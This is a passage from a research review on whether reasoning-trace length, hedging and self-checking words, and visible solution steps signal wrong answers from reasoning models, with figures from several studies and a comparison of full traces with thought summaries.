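Althoubi suggests that both studies are right about their own questions. A competition problem may need a few lines of working or several pages, so harder problems can lead any model that writes out its steps to write more, with or without reasoning training.

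Most of the questions in Devic and colleagues' study ask the model to choose between options or give a short fact. An ordinary model may answer almost all of these with a brief justification of similar length, which would leave little variation in length to separate wrong answers from right ones, the separation that AUROC measures. A reasoning model writes more on some questions than on others, so the length of its response can help predict errors.

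Guessing also limits any such signal on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

On GPQA-Diamond, where c is 0.25, Gemma-3-12B has an accuracy of 0.386 when unreadable answers are excluded. K is therefore about 0.18, and more than half of its right answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that the best possible signal would have an AUROC of 0.735 here. The limit is much higher with more options and higher accuracy, and on MMLU-Pro it is at least 0.98 for every model. Since the AUROC of length never exceeded 0.798 on multiple choice, guessing can only partly explain why length doesn't predict errors better.

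I don't think the effect of answer format is settled. All three of Althoubi's open-ended sets are mathematics, so subject and format change together. Devic and colleagues have two open-ended datasets outside mathematics, and length was not an unusually good predictor on them. For the four large reasoning models, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.84 on TriviaQA, which is open-ended, and 0.72 to 0.82 on MMLU, which is multiple choice. The important factor may be how much the necessary working varies from question to question, whether or not the questions offer options. Asking the same questions with and without options would help to separate the two effects.

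### What a long trace tells one user

An AUROC of 0.73 is typical of the reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested. If the lengths of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, perhaps after taking logarithms, the means of the curves are √2 × z(0.73), or about 0.87, standard deviations apart.

A cut-off on trace length that flags 20% of right answers as too long will flag about 51% of wrong ones. The table applies this rule to 1,000 answers from models of different accuracy.

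| Model accuracy | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 204 | 63% | 29% |
| 90% | 180 | 51 | 22% | 6% |
| 98% | 196 | 10 | 5% | 1% |

A flagged answer from the model that is 60% accurate is more likely wrong than right. But a user who rejected every flagged answer from the 90% accurate model would discard 180 right answers to avoid 51 wrong ones, even though the cue distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well for both models.

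A stricter cut-off makes little difference. If it flags only 5% of right answers, it catches about 22% of wrong ones, and for the model that is right 90% of the time, about a third of the flagged answers are wrong. A better signal also helps only a little. With an AUROC of 0.84, the highest in the version with numbers, the original rule catches 71% of the errors, but only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong.

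Length is more useful for deciding what to check. With the 90% model, a user who checks the flagged answers finds an error about once in every 4.5 checks, compared with once in ten when checking at random. With the 98% model, finding an error takes about 20 checks instead of 50. Whether 20 checks are worth doing depends on how much harm an error would do. In every row, about half of the wrong answers have traces of ordinary length, so a short trace is weak reassurance when the stakes are high.

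A user with more time could ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, Althoubi found that agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500, against 0.868 for length. Length adds little once the user has those eight answers. Althoubi weighted votes by length and other confidence signals in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than taking the most common answer.

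### The model's usual length

The rule above assumes that the user knows where to put the cut-off, which depends heavily on the model. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how many tokens models use, gives average token counts on mathematics of 4,100 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 6,700 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort, 53,100 for Kimi-K2.6 and 87,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at maximum effort. A trace of 15,000 tokens would be very long for Gemini-3.1-Pro and very short for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at maximum effort.

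The normal length of a trace also depends on the task. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro, 9,458 on GPQA-Diamond and 16,058 on AIME. A 9,000-token trace is therefore normal for a graduate-level science question from GPQA-Diamond but nearly double the average for MMLU-Pro. In the pooled data of Braun and colleagues, trace lengths on TriviaQA formed two peaks because the three models differ in how much they usually write.

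Even a trace that is long for its model does not always mean the same thing. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted each model's 450 answers to MATH-500 problems into ten equal groups by length and calculated each group's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth | Average length of longest tenth (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
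| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 84% | 62% | 44% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 87% | 51% | 24% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 80% | 67% | 73% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 76% | 69% | 84% | 8,898 |

For DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, length signals a likely error mainly when a trace is among the longest fifth. Differences in length among shorter traces predict little, and the shortest traces are not the most accurate. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, even the very longest traces do not signal a likely error. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a long trace is a sign of trouble in the first two models, while QwQ and Qwen3 produce long traces by default.

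I suspect part of this contrast comes from the set-up. The paper gives a cap of 8,192 tokens per trace, but the longest Qwen3 traces average more words than that, so the cap evidently did not limit that model. If it did limit DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, some of their longest answers are wrong only because they reached the cap. Each group also has just 45 answers, so a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

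Commercial models differ in similar ways. According to *OckBench*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini write gradually more as problems get harder. Gemini 3 Pro writes about 20,000 tokens on most problems regardless of difficulty, and token use in the Gemini family jumps to the limit on the hardest ones. A user of such a model would learn little about difficulty from moderate differences in length.

*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) compares the output lengths of right and wrong answers. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a median of 58 tokens when it was wrong and 40 when it was right, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote somewhat more when wrong. GPT-5.1's wrong answers had a lower median length than its right ones but a higher mean, because a few were extremely long. For GPT-5.1 on such tasks, extreme length is therefore a better warning sign than above-average length. These outputs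 are mostly very short, so they are weak evidence about traces of thousands of tokens.

Someone who often asks one model similar questions may learn what trace length is normal for it. A change of model or effort setting would make much of that experience obsolete. Althoubi found a similar problem with a formula that combined six confidence signals. After being fitted on Gemma-3 models, the formula still ranked the answers of Olmo-3 models well, but its estimates of the chance that an answer was right were off by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a formula fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Likewise, a length cut-off learned on one model may fail on another even if answers with longer traces are still more likely to be wrong.

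### Training for short traces

Long traces cost time and money, and many researchers are now training models to write less. This could affect the cue in either direction.

Much of a typical trace seems to be unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues took traces that led to right answers, stopped them early and made the model answer at once. Depending on the model and benchmark, they could remove between 61% and 93% of the steps on average and still get the right answer. They attribute the extra steps to rewards that depend only on correctness. In their mathematical model of training, another attempt can only raise the chance of success and carries no penalty, so stopping never increases the expected reward.

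Padding that is unrelated to whether the answer is right makes length a worse predictor of errors. If wrong answers needed 1,000 more tokens of working on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 in each group, length would have an AUROC of 0.76. Adding padding that varies independently with a standard deviation of 2,000 would lower the AUROC to 0.62. Training that removed only the padding would therefore make length a better predictor, but training that forced all answers towards the same length would eliminate the cue.

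Which of these is more likely depends on the details of the reward. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed maximum length during training. L1 sets a target length and penalises any deviation from it, whether the answer is right or wrong, which should bring the lengths of right and wrong answers closer together. The third method, from the developers of the Kimi models, rewards right answers for being shorter than others in their group but never rewards wrong answers for brevity, which should preserve or even widen the gap.

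The available results suggest that wrong answers often remain longer than right ones after a model is trained to give shorter responses. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises text that comes after the first correct answer in a trace, but only when the final answer is right. With the stronger version of this method, Qwen3-8B's average response fell from about 8,300 tokens to 5,900, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Right and wrong answers both became shorter, but wrong ones still tended to be longer on all three datasets for which the paper plots lengths.

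*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers, whether right or wrong. At first the traces shrank and accuracy held up. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer. So even rewarding short answers regardless of correctness did not reliably make right and wrong answers equally long.

These results describe averages and distributions. A direct test would compare the AUROC of length before and after brevity training on the same questions, and would have to include large commercial models, whose training methods are mostly secret. For now, it seems reasonable to expect length to remain a cue after moderate brevity training, but with a different cut-off. For example, a 6,000-token trace is shorter than average for the original Qwen3-8B but about average for the retrained one.

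Training a model to write less may change the wording of its traces more than their relative lengths. When Yi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, the share of its text devoted to checking and correcting itself fell by 14 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) reports that training for short traces lowers the entropy of the model's choices, while training for accuracy raises it. Lower entropy should mean fewer points where a trace could fork, and perhaps fewer words that a reader would take as hesitation.

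## Hesitation and hedging words

Hedging words and phrases, such as "maybe", "wait" or "perhaps", signal doubt or reconsideration. A reader who sees only a few paragraphs of a trace may notice hedging without being able to judge the trace's length. Traces that lead to wrong answers tend to contain more hedging, partly because they are longer. Hedging is a separate cue from length only if it helps to identify wrong answers among traces of similar length.

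### Counting hesitation

The simplest method is to count words from a list. In their study with 100 attempts per question, Junlin Wang and colleagues counted hedging markers, including "perhaps", "possibly" and "might", and what they call "thinking markers", such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". A response usually contained 5 to 30 markers. The researchers divided each count by the response's length and compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. In two models fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1, wrong attempts had a higher density of both kinds of marker.

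They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the markers whether a response was right. It scored an F1 of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. These scores mean little without knowing how often each model was right, because F1 rewards a classifier for guessing the more common outcome. If 76% of a model's responses were right, a classifier that labeled every response right would also score 0.86.

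Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured how likely a model was to begin each new paragraph of a trace with a given word. For the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in traces with right answers and 25.8% in traces with wrong ones. "Therefore" was more likely in right traces (4.1%) than in wrong ones (1.6%). For QwQ-32B, the largest difference was for "Alternatively", at 7.8% in right traces and 17.8% in wrong ones. A rate per paragraph does not automatically rise with trace length, but the comparison mixes easy and hard questions, so difficulty could explain part of these gaps.

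A word list misses doubt that a model expresses in other ways. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, instead labelled whole sentences, using categories that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people thinking aloud about mathematics. "Explore" covers tentative ideas, often with words like "maybe" and "suspect". "Monitor" covers remarks about how the work is going, such as that it is getting messy. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems, and its labels matched human labels for 86% of sentences in a test set.

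The researchers then used 500 traces from five open models to see which features went with right answers. The share of exploration was the strongest sign of a wrong answer, with a regression coefficient of −0.54. Exploration followed by monitoring (+0.41) or by fresh analysis of the problem (+0.31) was a sign of a right answer. Going straight from exploration to an answer (−0.41) or to verification (−0.45) was a sign of a wrong one. Verification may have been a bad sign because the model was checking an idea that it had not yet worked out. A "maybe" may therefore be less worrying if the model then checks its progress. However, the regression used 75 overlapping features and did not compare attempts at the same problem, so the individual coefficients are uncertain.

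Hedging also accompanies errors by large closed models, at least in short explanations. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, asked GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons and briefly explain each label. Across 30,300 labels, explanations for wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could". Explanations for right labels contained more words such as "because". These explanations are justifications written on request, so they are weak evidence about reasoning traces.

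### How SELFDOUBT works

In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) developed a score that needs only one trace. They assume that doubt matters less when the model then checks its work, so they count both hedging and checking words.

1. Four language models each list 50 words that an uncertain speaker would use, and 50 that accompany checking. Each model does this five times. A word stays if it appears in at least three of the five lists from at least three of the four models.
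2. An embedding model converts each word into a set of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers discard words that are far from the average for their group, then keep the ten closest.
3. They collect 90 traces from the model that they want to assess, without needing to know which answers are right. Any phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine traces is a candidate. It joins the model's hedging list if its meaning is clearly closer to the ten hedging words, or the checking list if it is clearly closer to the ten checking words.
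4. For each new trace, a program counts the hedging phrases (h) and the checking phrases (v) and calculates

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

A higher ratio means more doubt. Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a trace contains no checking words.

The ten hedging words from step 2 are "possibly", "seemingly", "maybe", "apparently", "probably", "presumably", "perhaps", "likely", "reportedly" and "seems". The checking words include "check", "recheck", "verifying" and "prove". Here is an invented trace for a puzzle about seats at a table:

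> Ann is probably in seat 1 and Ben in seat 2. That puts Cal in seat 3, or maybe seat 4. Let me check. Cal must be next to Ben, so it is seat 3. Perhaps "next to" includes the seat opposite, but B is the likely answer.

With the ten-word lists, h is 4 ("probably", "maybe", "perhaps" and "likely") and v is 1 ("check"), so the ratio is 4/2, or 2. The table shows how the ratio changes with the text.

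| Version of the trace | h | v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Without "Let me check" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| With two more checks | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Three times as long, same mix of words | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| No hedging words | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that the ratio still depends somewhat on length. The ratio also doesn't account for the result of a check, so "Let me check. That fails" lowers it as much as a successful check does.

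The ten words are only a starting point. They do not include "wait", the hesitation word in the train example at the start of this report, so that example would have a ratio of 0 despite its slip unless step 3 added the word. The added words can matter a lot. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.834 with Claude's own lists and 0.700 with only the ten-word lists. A reader who has a general sense of which words sound doubtful, but no experience with the particular model, may be closer to 0.700.

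The full SELFDOUBT score combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence, much as Devic and colleagues combined stated confidence with length.

### Traces with no hedging at all

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They obtained full traces from four models. The other three were commercial models that provide only thought summaries.

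| Model | Text available | Answers with no hedging | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Full trace | 31 of 722 (4.3%) | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Full trace | 77 of 794 (9.7%) | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 233 of 771 (30.2%) | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 205 of 798 (25.7%) | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 425 of 797 (53.3%) | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 406 of 798 (50.9%) | 94.8% |
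| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 7 of 775 (0.9%) | 57.1% |
| All | | 1,384 of 5,455 (25.4%) | 96.1% |

The models were right about 80.5% of the time overall, which implies an accuracy of about 75% for answers with at least one hedging phrase. A hedge or two is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, although the absence of hedging is strong evidence that it is right. A user who accepted only answers without hedging would accept 5% of the wrong answers but only 30% of the right ones, which gives a d' of about 1.1.

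Much of the link between hedging and wrong answers probably arises because harder questions lead to more of both. The study did not compare several attempts at the same question, which would have held difficulty constant.

One of the researchers re-examined the 54 answers that had no hedging but did not match the answer key, and attributed 30 to grading problems or errors in the key, 16 to ambiguous questions, and only 8 to real mistakes. Counting only those 8 as wrong would raise the accuracy of unhedged answers from 96.1% to 99.4%. But the check did not cover hedged answers marked wrong, some of which must have been grading problems too, so 99.4% cannot be fairly compared with the 80.5% for hedged answers. The original comparison of 96.1% with 80.5% is safer.

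### Full traces and thought summaries

The next table shows the average AUROC for each signal. Semantic entropy, included for comparison, measures how much ten answers to the same question differ in meaning, so it takes about ten times as much compute as the other signals.

| Signal | Full traces | Thought summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 |
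| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Length | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.757 | 0.720 |

With full traces, the ratio was a much better predictor than length, and SELFDOUBT did better than length and confidence combined in 9 of 12 tests. With summaries, the ratio and length were about equally good. SELFDOUBT did worse than the combination in 6 of 9 of those tests, but that could be due to chance.

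Gemini accounts for most of the ratio's drop in performance on summaries. For Claude and Grok, the ratio's AUROC averaged about 0.76 on summaries, almost the same as on full traces. For Gemini, it averaged 0.66, and length did far better than the ratio on BIG-Bench Hard, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.65.

The main problem with Gemini's result is that the no-hedging rule almost never applied, because 99% of its summaries contained something on its hedging list. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the summaries being too sparse to yield good phrases in step 3. The cut-off may also have contributed. The researchers set it separately for each model, and Gemini's was the loosest for hedging phrases (0.05, against 0.08 to 0.20 for the others), which could have let in ordinary words that express no doubt. The 57.1% in the earlier table is less of a concern, since four of the seven answers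 matched the key and the later check attributed the other three to grading problems.

More than a third of the summaries contained no hedging, compared with 18% of the full traces. Summarising may remove hedges, or Claude and Grok may hedge less than Qwen3. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because no model supplied both kinds of text. A direct test would count hedges in a trace and in a summary of the same trace.

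### Hedging at equal length

The number of hedging words in Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807 before Althoubi adjusted it for length by subtracting the number predicted from the trace's length. For example, if traces average three hedging words per 1,000 tokens, a 4,000-token trace with 14 and a 1,000-token trace with five both have two more than expected, so they get the same adjusted score. This adjustment lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length lowered it from 0.815 to 0.611, which leaves a weak signal.

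Han-yu Wang got a different result on H-ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles. Wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right traces of equal length (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69), after adjusting for the puzzle and the model. That is about one extra hedge every 400 words, which a reader would hardly notice without counting.

On Cortes, the yes-or-no questions about relations, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong traces, but it was not statistically significant. The models made few errors on this task, and the interval runs from 0.82 fewer to 2.45 more, so the result is weak evidence that hedging makes no difference there.

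The results from SELFDOUBT also suggest that hedging can be more than a by-product of length. For Qwen3-14B on BIG-Bench Hard, length had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while the hedge-to-verify ratio had 0.746. If the ratio reflected only length, it could not do so much better than length. The ratio beat length in 10 of the 12 tests with full traces, and both exceptions were on GPQA-Diamond.

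Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- Length is already a very good predictor on competition mathematics, which leaves little for hedging to add. On the multiple-choice questions in the SELFDOUBT study, length was a weaker predictor.
- Althoubi's hedging figures come from one model and one benchmark, and errors there are scarce. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong answers in eight attempts on only 25 of the 500 problems.
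- The word lists differ. Althoubi counted general expressions such as "maybe" and "wait", while Pandey and colleagues built a list for each model and took checking words into account.
- Adjusting for length can remove too much. If a model that is stuck writes both more text and more hedges, some of what the adjustment discards is real information about the error.

Adjusting for trace length matters less to a user than to a researcher. On a mathematics problem, a reader who can see the whole trace and knows how long the model's traces usually are may learn little from its hedges. But when only a short extract is visible, the reader cannot judge the length, and even a weak signal from the wording could help.

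### How training changes what the words mean

Reasoning training makes models express doubt much more often, but the doubt does not become a better guide to errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied 15,282 traces from 15 small models, with and without reasoning training, on six benchmarks of text and image questions. GPT-4o recorded whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours, such as planning, self-correction or acknowledging uncertainty. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

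lift = share of answers that are right when the behaviour is present − share that are right when it is absent

Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models, a threefold to sevenfold increase. Answers were less likely to be right when the model expressed doubt, by 13.9 percentage points for text models and 16.1 for models that also process images.

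Even that modest difference may come from how hard the problems are. When Qwen3-4B answered each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times with reasoning on, the accuracy of attempts that expressed doubt and those that didn't differed by less than one percentage point on average. Without reasoning training, attempts that expressed doubt were about nine points less accurate than those that didn't.

A cue that appears more often can be less useful. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. In the first model, hedging words appear in 30% of the traces that lead to wrong answers and 10% of those that lead to right ones, so when they appear, the answer is wrong 43% of the time. In the second, they appear in 80% of the traces that lead to wrong answers and 70% of those that lead to right ones, so when they appear, the answer is wrong only 22% of the time, barely above the overall error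 rate of 20%.

Self-correction showed the opposite pattern. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B's reasoning attempts were 27 percentage points more accurate when the model revised an earlier step. This supports the more hopeful reading of the train example, in which the model corrects its mistake and gets the right answer. It also means that "wait" isn't always a bad sign, since it can introduce either a correction or aimless doubt. However, GPT-4o had the correct answer while labelling the traces, so it may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when the final answer was right.

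Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in mathematics solutions from 120 versions of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

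How often a model writes "wait" therefore depends heavily on how it was trained. The last column of this table is a simple projection from the rates.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Expected in a 5,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Below 0.01 | 0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 0.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9 | 20 |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | 12.7 | 63 |

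OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B tends to use different hedging words. It begins sentences with "perhaps" 28 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 140 times in a 5,000-token trace. A reader familiar only with Qwen3.8's traces would probably take this as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

A model can also keep using a word while the word's meaning shifts. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one inserted arithmetic error, and checking whether the model wrote "wait" within two sentences.

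| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

After training, "wait" distinguished errors from correct steps better, but it also appeared more often after correct steps. Because most steps in a typical trace are correct, most "wait"s are false alarms. If one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the trained model's "wait"s would follow an error. Some would introduce remarks that express no doubt, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1".

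The test also concerns errors in individual steps, not in the final answer. A model may later correct these errors, so even if "wait" reliably follows them, it is not necessarily a reliable sign that the final answer is wrong.

Hwang and colleagues found that the words accompanying wrong answers depend more on how a model was trained than on its size. The lists of these words were nearly the same for R1-Distill models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with "Wait" and "Alternatively" at the top. The lists differed more among three 32-billion-parameter models with different training. What a user has learned about one model's wording may therefore partly apply to a larger model from the same family, but it could be useless for a model from another family.

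Small amounts of training can teach a model to use the words without the same benefit. s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, compared with about 800,000 for R1-Distill. To see what the word achieved, Hwang and colleagues interrupted traces at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give the right answer. The probability often jumped suddenly. Before that jump, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s as R1-Distill, but each was only about a quarter as likely to lead to a large increase. (Other "wait"s came after the jump, when the model was rechecking an answer it had already found.)

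Hesitation is associated with wrong answers but may not cause them. Preventing R1-Distill-32B from writing the words most associated with wrong answers lowered its average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%. QwQ-32B's fell from 74.7% to 70.1%. The blocked words include ordinary ones such as "In" and "If", so the test does not isolate hesitation, but the result fits the idea that models hesitate when they have difficulty with a problem and that hesitating sometimes helps them solve it.

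### Wrong answers without hesitation

In the SELFDOUBT study, the eight real mistakes among the unhedged answers had an average stated confidence of 97.8%, so checking for both hedging words and low stated confidence would not have caught them. Such errors were rare in the study, but it used only multiple-choice reasoning problems. They might be more common on open-ended questions, where a model that misremembers an obscure fact may have no reason to hesitate.

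Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident without making it right. Althoubi cites two studies that found this kind of effect. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning increased models' confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

This could happen when a model uses a tentative memory as a premise. Suppose a model is asked who was prime minister when a treaty was signed. It writes "probably 1846" for the date, works out who held office that year, finds that name among the options and concludes that everything fits. A wrong date could easily have led to one of the options too, so the match does not confirm the date. By the end of the trace, the model has dropped "probably" without ever confirming the date, so a reader who skips to the end would miss the only sign of doubt.

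In Althoubi's data, switching on reasoning made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Asking again is therefore less likely to expose an error, because the model may repeat it.

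The probability that the model assigned to its final answer also became a less reliable guide to whether the answer was correct. In a formula that combined six signals, a higher probability counted in favour of the 8-billion-parameter model's answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. The 32-billion-parameter model did not show this reversal. A model may have already settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the probability mainly reflects how strongly the trace supported that answer. These results measure the model's internal confidence and are only indirect evidence about how confident its text sounds.

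Repetition can also be a sign that a trace is wrong. On Cortes, Han-yu Wang found no clear difference in hedging, but the share of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in right traces of equal length. The wrong traces also had a less varied vocabulary. A reader who looked only for "maybe" and "wait" could miss a model that repeats itself in confident language.

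## What users are shown and what mistakes it reveals

Most of the evidence on length and hedging comes from open-weight models, whose traces anyone can read in full. Users of the best-known commercial models usually see much less of the trace.

### What each provider shows

According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers releases up to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company does not expose raw traces. Developers using the API, which connects other software to the models, get a thought summary only if they request one. The API also reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

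ChatGPT shows summaries too. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a summarizer model that reviews the text and blocks harmful content. It gives developers two reasons not to show users a raw trace, which may contain harmful material or instructions meant to stay private. Competition was also part of why OpenAI withheld the full traces of its early reasoning models, according to the news report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). Rivals can train models on a stronger model's output, a practice called distillation, and OpenAI's guide describes some of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against this.

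Anthropic and Google also supply summaries. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their APIs provide only summaries. The companies' own apps may show more or less than their APIs do. DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users the whole trace from DeepSeek-R1. According to the 2025 news report, one advantage of this is that the steps can help users notice when the model is going wrong.

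Each kind of display preserves different cues:

| What the user sees | Trace length | Hedging words | Steps to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes | Yes | Everything the model wrote |
| Thought summary | Partly, if longer traces get longer summaries | Some, and the rewrite may add others | Main steps, perhaps with details missing or wrong |
| Token count | Exact | No | No |
| Waiting time | Approximate | No | No |
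| Answer only | No | No | No |

A developer who never sees the trace can still measure its length exactly, while someone reading a summary may have only a vague idea of it. Summaries keep some of the signal from the trace's wording, since SELFDOUBT's hedge-to-verify ratio predicted errors only slightly less well from summaries than from full traces.

OpenAI's guide includes a reasoning summary of nearly 80 words for the question "What is the capital of France?", which the model answers in six. The word "might" appears only in a remark that it might be nice to mention the city's charm. A reader who took length or hedging as a warning would be misled. Summaries can also introduce mistakes. The 2025 news report describes OpenAI's early summaries as "at times erroneous", so an error in a summary does not prove that the original trace contained it.

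The reasoning shown to users can change while the model stays the same. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, reports that summaries disappeared from the company's coding tool on 9 July 2026, although the API still supplied them. The wait for the first words also no longer shows how long GPT-6 reasoned, because since October it has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

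### Errors in the steps

A user who can see the steps may try to find the mistake directly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked for numbered steps, so these are written solutions, not the models' hidden traces, which are probably messier. Physicists checked 174 solutions and two AI models checked all 237, looking for the first false statement. The lead author settled disagreements.

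| Final answer | False step | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 130 |
| Right | Yes | 24 |
| Wrong | Yes | 83 |

Every wrong answer came with at least one false step. A reader who spotted every false step and rejected any solution containing one would catch all 83 wrong answers, but would also reject 24 of the 154 right ones.

Readers could avoid most of those 24 rejections by checking whether the answer depends on the error they found. In eight of the solutions, the error was in an idea that the model later repaired or was only exploring. In seven it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer by a broken argument. In one of them, the model had to determine, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. It argued that the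 *amplitude* goes down and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right by luck.

Finding the error is difficult, even for experts. When the physicists and the AI reviewers both named a false step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. People may be able to tell that something is wrong without agreeing on where. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether there was any error and 43% of the time on the exact step.

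The study tested eight AI models as checkers, but it did not test ordinary readers. Without being given the correct answer, the models flagged an average of 62% of the flawed solutions and 34% of the sound ones, and they identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones.

What these checkers were told about the answer strongly affected their judgments. When the researchers told seven of them that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they flagged flawed solutions 39 percentage points less often than when they had no answer to compare. In 98 of the 177 cases where a checker had previously found the exact error, it now accepted the solution. When the researchers presented a wrong answer as the correct one for a sound solution, the checkers raised many false alarms, and 83% of the new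 ones flagged a step in the middle of the working. People may react differently, but a user who already trusts the model could easily overlook a mistake in the same way.

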